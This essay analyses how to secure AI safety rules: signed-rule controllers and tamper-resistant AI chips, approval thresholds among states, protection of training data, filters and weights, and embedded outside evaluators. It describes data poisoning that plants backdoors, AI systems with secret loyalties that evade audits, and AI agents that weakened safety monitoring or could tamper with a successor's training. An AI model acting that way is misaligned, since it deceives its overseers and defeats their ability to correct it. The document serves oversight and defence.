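Many safety rules are secret for similar reasons. The messaging app Signal publishes nearly all its code but not its spam filter, because spammers would read it and adapt, as Thomas and colleagues note. If a guardian AI screened orders for synthetic DNA, its full list of hazardous sequences would be more dangerous to publish, since it could show an attacker what to make. SecureDNA, an existing screening system, compares orders with its list in scrambled form, so the DNA manufacturer cannot read the list and SecureDNA cannot read the order.

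Apple's critics mainly feared that somebody would add entries to its list, but with DNA, an insider is more likely to want one removed. Apple's supplier rule would make removal easier, because with only two suppliers, either could remove an entry by dropping it. A DNA list should instead keep an entry until several suppliers agree to delete it, although a mistaken entry would then block legitimate research for longer.

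The useful proof changes in the same way. A regulator would want proof that the smallpox virus is on the list. This inclusion proof would reveal little to an attacker, because the virus's genetic sequence is already public. A threshold of 30 matches would make no sense here, because a single order could cause a disaster.

Publishing a single hash of the list would still show whether every screening machine had the same version. A short secret rule needs an extra precaution. Suppose the water utility keeps secret how many failed logins make its guardian AI lock the control panel. Anyone could compute the hashes of "3", "4" and "5" and see which matched the published hash. The utility should add a long random number to the rule before computing the hash, and give that number only to its auditors.

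Someone still has to check that the secret entries are correct. Thomas and colleagues would give "privileged" auditors access to the list and the original harmful material, while other auditors would see only what users chose to show them. Adding privileged auditors would make it harder for a faction to corrupt them all, but each one could also leak the list. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five auditors and 18% with 20. The organisation could limit the damage by dividing the list into four parts and assigning five of the 20 auditors to each. Five auditors would still check each entry, and a single leak would expose only a quarter of the list.

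## Two designs that load only signed rules

Apple could have repurposed its scanner with a software update, because an iPhone installs whatever Apple signs. Two proposals from 2025 describe devices that could require signatures from several people or governments before loading new rules. Wang and colleagues' Governable AI framework puts a controller between an AI system and the machinery it operates. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would seal a similar controller in with the chips on which companies train and run AI models.

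### A checkpoint for every command

In a self-driving car, the AI sends each command to a small program on the controller called the rule enforcement module, which checks the command against the rules and the car's current state. The module passes on acceptable commands. For any other command, it either substitutes a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing, or returns an error so that the AI can try again. For example, if the AI commands a sharper turn than the rules allow at the car's current speed, the module sets the steering to the largest permitted angle.

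The module applies fixed logic, without probabilities, and is not an AI, so that engineers can test it exhaustively. Wang and colleagues design it to withstand a worst-case AI that has read all the source code, can find every vulnerability and is trying to cause a catastrophe.

A new set of rules reaches the controller in ten steps:

1. The signer plugs a USB key into an offline signing terminal.
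2. The signer starts the terminal's signing program and asks it to sign the rules.
3. The program computes the hash of the rules.
4. It sends the hash to a cryptographic chip inside the USB key.
5. The chip signs the hash with its secret key.
6. The program collects the signature.
7. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the controller.
8. The module computes the hash of the rules it has received.
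9. It checks the signature with the signer's public key.
10. It loads the rules if the signature matches the hash.

The copying in step 7 needs no protection, because any change to the file on the way would make the final check fail. The chip in the USB key generates its own secret key and has no function for exporting it, so malicious software on the terminal can't copy that secret key. A separate terminal signs the module itself.

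But the chip receives only a hash, so it can't show the signer which file it is signing. If someone had replaced the signing program, the screen at the water utility could show a chlorine limit of 4 milligrams while the chip signed a file that set it at 40. The terminal should prevent this by running only signing software that itself has a valid signature. The signer could also use another computer to check the finished signature against the approved text.

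Wang and colleagues also offer k-of-n approval for the rules, which they compare to a majority vote in a parliament. The module needs at least as much protection as the rules, because it contains the public key for checking them. Anyone who could sign a new module could insert their own public key and then approve rules alone.

### Nine attack paths

Wang and colleagues list nine ways in which an unsafe command could get through.

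| Attack path | Main defence |
|---|---|
| Bugs in the module | Simple code, exhaustive testing and formal verification |
| Inadequate rules | None, because the design assumes that the rules are adequate |
| The AI controls the brakes directly | The operating system lets only the module use them |
| Someone alters the module | A signature check before it loads |
| Someone alters the operating system | A security chip checks it at startup |
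| Someone compromises the security platform itself | The platform protects itself against software attacks |
| Someone alters the signing program | The same checks, on the signing terminal |
| Someone alters the rules | The module checks their signature |
| The signing key leaks | The key never leaves its chip |

Most of these defences depend on one another. The AI would have to defeat the operating system to reach the brakes directly. The operating system, the module and the signing program all rely on the security platform (the security chip and its supporting software), so if the platform failed, several defences would fail with it.

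Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive programs inside a processor. SGX differs from the security chip in Governable AI, but its history is a reason to doubt any platform whose security depends on being flawless.

### What the proof proves

The formal proof is short. Let A be the module that its developers signed, and m the file that the controller is about to run. The controller runs m only if

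verify(sign(hash(A), secret key), public key) = hash(m)

In the proof, verifying undoes signing, so the left side equals hash(A). The proof also assumes that two different files never have the same hash, a safe assumption in practice, so m must be A. The same argument shows that the rules in force are the ones the signers signed. Wang and colleagues then assume that these rules are good enough for the module to turn any command, in any situation, into an acceptable one. If so, no AI can get an unacceptable command past the module.

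The proof therefore shows that the controller runs the signed files, but not that the files are the right ones. It does not cover signers who are bribed or threatened, however many people must sign. Wang and colleagues treat the completeness of the rules as out of scope.

They also exclude physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the AI's output directly to the controls. This is a serious omission for a guardian AI, because a technician at the plant could make the same connection with a soldering iron. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a subtler physical attack, in which an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that the check passes by mistake.

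Even against software attacks, the proof covers only part of the design. It stops at the module's output, so it does not show that the brakes receive commands only from the module. Its formulas also omit version numbers, so last year's signed rules would pass the same check. The prototype's update procedure does verify the version number, which is necessary to prevent rollback to older rules.

### Tests of the prototype

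Wang and colleagues tested the module by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, navigate simple maps. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times. Without the module, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. With the module, it succeeded every time at every size. When the model proposed a move off the road, the module rejected it and returned the reason, and the model planned again until it produced a legal step.

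The result shows that a checker can compensate for a weak planner when the rule is simple and a wrong move is easy to recognise. It provides little evidence about whether a checker can stop a capable AI that is looking for a harmful action the rules permit.

The other tests concerned tampering. Linux blocked attempts to run an altered module or open an altered rules file, and it recorded each attempt. Another program also failed to open the port to the controls. However, the sample code identifies that port by its file name, so a program with full privileges could probably get round the check by giving the port a second name. The tests used standard Linux security features, which makes the design cheap to build.

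### Rules for AI chips, approved by states

FlexHEGs are meant to resist physical attacks, even by governments. The idea came from Dalrymple (often known as Davidad), who also proposed ARIA's gatekeeper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys inside and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

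The guarantee processor could be limited to verification. A country could then prove to its rivals, for example, that it had not trained any model above an agreed size on these chips, without revealing how its models work. Software alone could in theory prove some of these claims, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes the necessary cryptography as "egregiously expensive" for AI. The guarantee processor could instead enforce rules, for instance by halting a large training run unless the model passed certain safety tests.

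For chips that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a basic configuration with three parts:

- All the approvers must sign a change to the rules. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would put their public keys in each device during assembly.
- Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then stops working until its owner installs a new one.
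- A majority of the approvers can extend the life of the current version.

Unanimous approval means that no approver has to live under a new rule it opposes, but it also lets the approver least worried about a danger stop the others from acting against it. Adding approvers slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them is unworried. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single approver's place.

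The rules expire because the owner of a data centre might otherwise never install a stricter version. Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which each chip regularly needs a new licence that names the oldest version it may run. Operators could deliver the licences by hand to data centres with no internet connection. If the rules or licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to that long. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad wanted chips to accept new rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency.

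### One state holds out

Suppose three states must all approve each version of the rules, and version 7 expires on 1 April. If one state refused to sign version 8 and no extension were possible, every chip under the agreement would stop working that day. That state could demand major concessions in return for its signature. It would have even more leverage if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running, because the shutdown would then harm only the others.

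This is why Aarne and Petrie let a majority extend the current version. The other two states could sign an extension of version 7 and go on negotiating. But any two of the three could also jointly refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

If one signature were enough for an extension, the chips would stop only if all three refused, but any one of them alone could keep the old rules in force.

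Extensions also favour the rules already in force. A state that disliked a stricter version 8 would only have to withhold its signature, leaving the others to choose between extending the old rules and a worldwide shutdown. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite policy of letting any approver stop the chips, so that AI development could continue only with every approver's consent. They think this would be more feasible if it applied only to chips used for research, while chips that run existing models, in hospitals for example, could keep working under simpler rules.

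### A secret extension

States could cheat by using their power to extend old rules. All three might publicly sign a stricter version 8, and then two of them might secretly sign an extension of version 7 and use it in some of their data centres. The chips there would work normally, because nothing in the extension shows that version 8 exists.

The number of states that would have to cheat follows from the thresholds. If a new version needs a signatures, an extension needs b, and there are n approvers, then the number that sign both is at least

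a + b − n

*Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) gives the special case in which both thresholds are k, for a network whose members sign batches of financial transactions. In that case, 2k − n dishonest signers can get two conflicting versions approved. In the basic configuration, every approver must sign a new version, so a equals n and the general formula gives b. With five approvers and extensions that need a majority, at least three approvers would have to sign both versions.

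Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies besides raising the threshold. Each chip could send other states signed proof of the version it has installed, and protection against rollback would stop its owner from returning to version 7 afterwards. This works for chips that other states can contact, but a government could still claim that a shipment of chips had been lost and run them in a hidden data centre.

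Another remedy is for each approver to keep its secret key in its own guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed. After signing version 8 for April to June, the processor would refuse to sign an extension of version 7 for the same months. To cheat, a government would have to break into its own processor. An urgent correction to version 8 would also cover some of the same months, so the processor would need a way to allow corrections without also allowing secret extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

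A public transparency log could also let every approver see each extension, if chips accepted extensions only with an inclusion proof from the log. Operators could carry the proof to an isolated data centre along with the extension file.

### States without a veto

A larger group of states might prefer to vote, with k of n votes needed for a change. Some states could have more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie think that large companies might even negotiate a vote. They warn that members could collude against a state that lacked the votes to block a change. For example, the members might pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or threaten to pass one unless a leading country shared its technology.

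Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs n − k votes to protect itself, but it needs n − k + 1. If there are ten votes (n) and a change needs seven (k), a state with three votes can't block the change, because the other seven are enough. A government that had negotiated for three votes would discover the mistake only when it was outvoted. It needs four votes to block a change.

Major states would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring back many of the problems of unanimous approval. But if the greatest danger is that one state will become too powerful, voting has an advantage, because the others can restrain that state without its consent. States might accept this if none of them knew which would be in the lead.

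In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update may contain a new list of approvers or a new value of k, so a bare majority could remove all the other approvers in a single update. They would allow different thresholds for different changes, such as a small majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range and a larger one for replacing the whole system. Changes to the list of approvers should need the highest threshold.

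### A baseline for chips with expired rules

When a chip's rules expire, it could revert to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. The baseline would be a simple, restrictive set of rules that no later update can take away. Under it, small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside world might still run any program, while larger groups might run only models that the approvers had already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it limits what the approvers can forbid.

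A baseline would give states much less leverage from holding out, because a failed negotiation would interrupt the training of the largest models but not most everyday uses of AI. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could fall back on the baseline whenever they disliked a new rule. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

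The baseline is also difficult to design. If it allows too much, owners can avoid the real rules by letting them expire, and if it allows too little, it is hardly different from a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne also point out that nobody could repair a security flaw in a permanent baseline without the chip owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early flexHEGs to have such a baseline.

A baseline would suit the water utility better than a shutdown. If its rules expired during a dispute, the guardian AI could hold the chlorine dose within a conservative range and leave everything else to the operators. The engineers would have to be very sure of that range, because they could not easily change it.

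### Rules that may only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can become more permissive but never stricter. This is easy to build because the designers can leave out expiry. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them something new, and no group of states could impose a burdensome rule on chips already in use.

Normally this would be a poor safety policy, because people learn about new dangers after a technology is in use. It makes more sense if the rules start out very strict. For example, after a serious AI accident, states might ban all computations above a moderate size and then add exceptions for the kinds they find to be safe. But improved algorithms could eventually make computations below the size limit dangerous, and the states would not be able to lower the limit.

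The ratchet protects chip owners from abusive restrictions, but it doesn't protect against an insider who wants to weaken a safety rule. If a faction obtained one false exception, the honest approvers could never withdraw it from the chips that had installed it. A ratchet that only let rules become stricter would be more useful against the insiders that a guardian AI has to withstand, although the utility would then be unable to correct a limit that was too strict.

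### Why the authors gave up on binding future rules

Davidad's original idea went further than a ratchet. An update could permanently narrow the range of later updates, so the states controlling the chips could promise never to use them for certain purposes. The approvers could also change who approved updates, so one country might start the system and later share control of it. No update would let an authority secretly spy on the chips' owners.

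Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged in 2025 that limits on future updates are most likely infeasible for early flexHEGs. The chip would have to decide whether each proposed rule was of a forbidden kind. Designers would therefore need a formal language for writing every rule, and a precise definition in that language of something like a "backdoor". The language would have to be rich enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet but simple enough for people to reason about. The program that enforced the limits would have to be permanent, so designers would have to get it right the first time.

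Some limits are hard to express. States would want a guarantee that no future rule will favour one country over another, but a rule that never mentions a country can still favour one, for example by restricting a type of chip that only one country makes. Even if the technology worked, those with the power to write the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the chips only for verification, with no forced updates. Owners could also make binding commitments by placing their own chips under a rule that even they could not remove for a fixed period. For example, two rival companies could each promise not to train a model above a certain size for a year, and each could check that the other's chips would enforce the promise. If both had agreed to renew early, each company would learn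 of a missed renewal by the other before the limit ended.

### If one state breaks the chips

Aarne and Petrie have another reason to favour verification. Suppose a state discovers a flaw that can quickly disable the rules on large numbers of chips, and secretly uses it on its own. If the others become suspicious and propose to relax the rules on their chips, the requirement for unanimous approval, which was meant to protect every state, lets the cheating state veto the change and keep the others restricted. If the chips only verified compliance instead of enforcing the rules, the others could abandon their restrictions as soon as they detected the violation.

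They estimate when cheating would pay with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an unrestricted race to develop AI is worth W. Let d be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the state that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race is worth nothing. A state does better by keeping the agreement if

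W × (1 − d) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. Defeat by a rival is also no better than a catastrophe in the model. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which would make cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

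### Trusting the chips themselves

All these arrangements assume that the chips contain the right public keys. A factory insider who replaced one during assembly would have changed the list of approvers before the chip ever received a rule. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of rival groups of states in the factories and send a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for thorough testing. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one would be

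1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sampling has only a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered device, and one such device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore works best against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model.

Rival groups of states that could not agree on a manufacturer might each supply a guarantee processor. The device would lock if the two processors gave different results, so each group would need to trust only its own processor. The groups would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the part that compares the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different group.

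### Progress and criticism

Petrie and Aarne thought flexHEGs would need to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach their full potential, because companies were already planning huge data centres. In April 2026 Ansari still classed the verification functions of flexHEGs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated joint cryptographic control of training runs lower, as "speculative", and reported that no prototype existed. Open questions included who would choose the approvers and what should happen if one did not respond. Ansari also expected many states to reject any system that let others switch off their chips remotely.

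Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chips can check that their firmware is genuine and report on their own configuration. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have used existing security features to test an AI model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. The enclosure may be the hardest part. Davidad was confident that engineers could produce software without exploitable bugs, but less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties, along with designing and verifying a secure processor.

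Ansari raises two further concerns about the guarantee processor. It is a single point of failure because everything passes through it, and no published work shows how much it would slow the AI chip down.

Even a successful design would take years to come into wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development. They hope that adding parts to existing chips, or changing their firmware, could take two to four years if all went well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few guarantees or none. Because of such delays, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing simpler measures in parallel, including offline licensing. In one version that Ansari describes,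 a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance.

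## From the approved text to the trained model

The controller in *Governable AI* applies its signed rules exactly as written. If the guardian AI is instead a trained model, a signature on the rulebook guarantees much less. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights until its answers score well, and the rulebook's text affects this process only indirectly rather than being copied into the model.

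Suppose the water utility trains a guardian on the approved chlorine rule. Staff or another AI model first write thousands of practice cases based on the rule. A filter, a program that removes faulty or suspicious material, checks these cases and the general text from which the guardian learns language. The guardian then answers the cases, and a grader, often another model, scores the answers. If the cases leave out automated operators, or the grader accepts answers that allow two increases of 3 milligrams, the guardian will learn a weaker rule than the committee approved. The committee's signature and hash will still be valid because nobody has changed the approved text.

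Banerjee and Aarne focus on protecting the weights, the training data and the filters. They do not discuss graders separately, but a company could protect a grader in much the same way as a filter, since both help decide what the model learns.

### Weights in service

A finished model is the easiest part to check. The company computes the hash of the weights it approved, then regularly compares it with the hash of the model serving customers. If someone has swapped in a different model, the hashes won't match. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run this comparison through the hardware, presumably because an insider who controlled the software could make it report the expected hash.

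They would also require several people to approve a model before it goes into service, and an independent check that the model in service is the approved one. A log would record who approved the model, what tests it had passed and how it was supposed to behave. The utility could include the hash of the rulebook in the description of intended behavior, so that an investigator could see which version of the chlorine rule each guardian was meant to follow.

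### Nothing to compare during training

During training the weights change at every step, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. A hash taken at the end can show that nobody has altered the model since, but not whether somebody interfered earlier.

One way to check is to repeat the training, as with reproducible builds, but two runs on the same data normally produce different weights. Thousands of chips may add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding differences grow as training continues. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that give identical results, so that independent auditors could repeat them. Repeating an entire run would cost about as much as the original, so auditors would probably have to choose short stretches to repeat.

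A company could also keep a complete record of the training, which might include the data, settings and random numbers used in each step, and the weights before and after it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving only a 32-byte hash per step would take about 3 megabytes. The hashes would make it hard to rewrite the record later, but they would not show whether each step had followed correctly from the last.

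### Training data and filters

An attacker may need to change very little of the training data. Anthropic researchers needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in their experiments. The documents averaged 1,150 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), for a total of fewer than 300,000. That would be about three billionths of the training data for a hypothetical model that Banerjee and Aarne consider, which is trained on 100 trillion tokens.

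Reading a sample of the data would therefore be nearly useless. If the documents were of average length, there would be about 87 billion of them, and a random sample of a million would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of the 250. The experiments used much smaller models than this hypothetical one, so the number of documents needed might be different, but it would have to be vastly larger for sampling to be a good defence.

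Banerjee and Aarne instead want companies to control how the data can change. They suggest write-once storage, which people can read but not overwrite. Several people would have to approve any change to a dataset, and the company would keep copies in different places and regularly recompute their hashes. A log of every change and filtering step would help investigators find where poisoned material entered. The company would also record the address and collection date of text from the web, and which model wrote any AI-generated text.

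These measures protect data only after the company stores it. If a document was already poisoned when it arrived, write-once storage will preserve the poisoned version and its hash will match at every inspection, so the company also depends on its filters to catch such documents.

Filters need several approvers and a log of changes too. Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing the work between teams so that no insider understands the whole system, though they acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who did understand it. A company can test a filter by occasionally planting samples the filter should catch. If it misses them, somebody may have tampered with it. Passing is weaker evidence that nobody has, because it shows only that the filter still catches the kinds of poison its owners know about.

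Banerjee and Aarne think these measures slow people down enough to keep companies from adopting many of them, and they want research into making them less of a burden. A researcher who runs 20 small experiments a day would struggle to wait for a colleague to approve each one. Companies could reserve the strictest controls for models they intend to release, but an experimental model that writes training data or grades answers can affect a released model.

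### Signed weights and unsigned settings

Other files control how a model is used. Templates put the user's question into a standard form and may edit the answer, while settings control things such as the output format. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, conclude that developers routinely verify the weights but leave these files weakly protected, even though they directly affect what the model does. Grok's trouble in July 2025 also began in code outside the model, which added retired instructions to its prompt.

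The utility should therefore sign the weights, prompt, templates, settings and connecting code as one release. If it signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's model with last year's settings, which is the kind of mixture that TUF's snapshot prevents.

For standards that the US government might publish, Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies prove to users which model and system prompt they are dealing with. They also propose "model spec attestation", which is proof that a company trained a model on a particular rulebook. This would come closest to connecting the approved text with the deployed model, but they leave open how to provide it. One possibility is a chain of signed records, like in-toto's, that runs from the rulebook through the practice cases, filters and graders to the final weights.

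Even a complete chain would prove only that the company used the text, not that the model learned it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, and this can happen without any tampering. The utility would still have to test whether its guardian refuses the commands it should refuse.

### Leaders as attackers

The people who run the company are the most able to get round these safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

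In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. One danger they describe is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its owner or the public while covertly advancing someone else's interests. A guardian AI with a secret loyalty might enforce its rulebook on everyone except one person, and pass ordinary tests because it enforced the rules on the testers.

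They start from the fact that leaders have always needed other people's help. As of April 2025, they thought giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty would take so much technical work that somebody would very probably notice. They expect this protection to disappear if AI systems take over AI research. A chief executive could then give the work to AI systems that obey orders, with few or no employees left to object or tell a journalist. Each generation of secretly loyal systems could make the next one loyal too, until governments and armies were using them. A government that inspected a system only when buying it might be years too late.

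Forethought proposes checks at several stages:

- Different human teams would control different stages of development, even if AI systems could do all the work.
- Several people would review all the code used to develop a model.
- The company would compute a hash of the weights immediately after training, keep it in several safe places and check the model against it regularly.
- Independent auditors would look for hidden aims. They would have access to the model's inner workings, the training data, the code and the history of changes to that code.
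- Security controls would apply to the most senior executives as well as to everyone else.

The hash would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended, so the company would have to rely on the other checks to detect it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these checks. They still consider them worthwhile, partly because a government can't change the terms of service for the AI systems it buys without the company's agreement, and partly because many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Checks that reduce productivity only slightly should also last longer, since a leader would have a weaker excuse for abolishing them.

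### How likely secret loyalties are

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee examines how likely and feasible the threat is. A secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the model is loyal in the way its secret master intended, can hide this loyalty, and is capable enough and used widely enough to do serious harm.

Training often has unintended effects, so a model could become loyal in the wrong way and give itself away. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop an attacker for long, and expects models to become dangerous enough once they can do AI research on their own. Concealment is the least certain of the three. Developers can read much of a model's reasoning and cut off any channels they don't monitor, which counterintelligence officers can't do with a human spy, but Banerjee doubts that this advantage will last as models become more capable.

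Some early evidence supports taking the threat seriously. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have trained hidden loyalties into openly available models, and that audits that examined only the models' behaviour missed some of them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, also mentions Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions. xAI called the habit unintended, so it may not have been a secret loyalty. But an outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether it was deliberate.

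Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than aims a model develops by accident. An attacker is unlikely to control every AI company, so a government could have models from several companies check one another. Auditors would also know whose interests to test for. Banerjee counts roughly 25 people who deserve the most attention, such as company leaders and senior officials, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. And a company that catches an attacker can lock that person out.

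These advantages shrink when the attacker is the company's own leader, because there may be nobody there with the power to lock the leader out. Banerjee suggests monitoring what people tell AI researchers to do, because a human attacker would have to give the instruction somewhere, but also warns that executives can bypass monitoring. Comparing models from different companies also requires rivals of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest.

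Even if secret loyalties prove rare, the safeguards against them would also catch a careless employee or a thief with stolen credentials. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely.

### AI agents with access to the pipeline

AI agents already work inside the companies that develop them, and an agent that can edit training code or monitoring software is an insider. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

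Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its aims. Companies want to automate model training, so the agent would not need a stolen password. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' concern about a recent evaluation that found Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly.

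A company can apply to agents the rules it should already have for employees. It can give each agent access only to the files it needs, keep a log of its actions that it cannot edit, and forbid it to approve its own work. The amount of code to review is a harder problem. If agents write most of the code, requiring two people to read every change may make the agents far less useful, and tired reviewers may start to approve whatever they see.

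### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing the model and using it internally. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because its business is testing AI models and it now has one of these assignments. The argument still applies to a hash taken after training, which also comes too late to address risks that arise during development.

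| Assessor | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of the company's models and publish the results |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on scores |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Investigate whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would be able to tell |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own tests of how models behave |
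| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training |

Anthropic has gone further in the access it gives. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

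OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on their task, its assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

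In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

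Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise. The article quotes Apollo Research's terms for publication, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but do not let it request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. METR used a similar safeguard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies and included a statement that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions.

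A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo Research cannot publish anything it learns in them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and it may suit an inquiry into how models behave. It would work badly if an employee said that an executive had ordered a secret change to the training data, because the company's leaders might be the ones deciding whether to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which would at least warn outsiders.

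Assessors may also face financial pressure, because an assessor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient with it, even if a contract guarantees the right to publish. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

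As announced, none of the four assignments at OpenAI is to check whether the company trained its models on its published rulebook. An assessor with access to the training data, graders and approval records could try to check this one rule at a time. For example, the assessor could find the practice cases based on the principle on side effects, check that the grader scored them according to the current wording, and then test the finished model. Somebody would have to repeat these checks for each new model, long after a six-week visit had ended.
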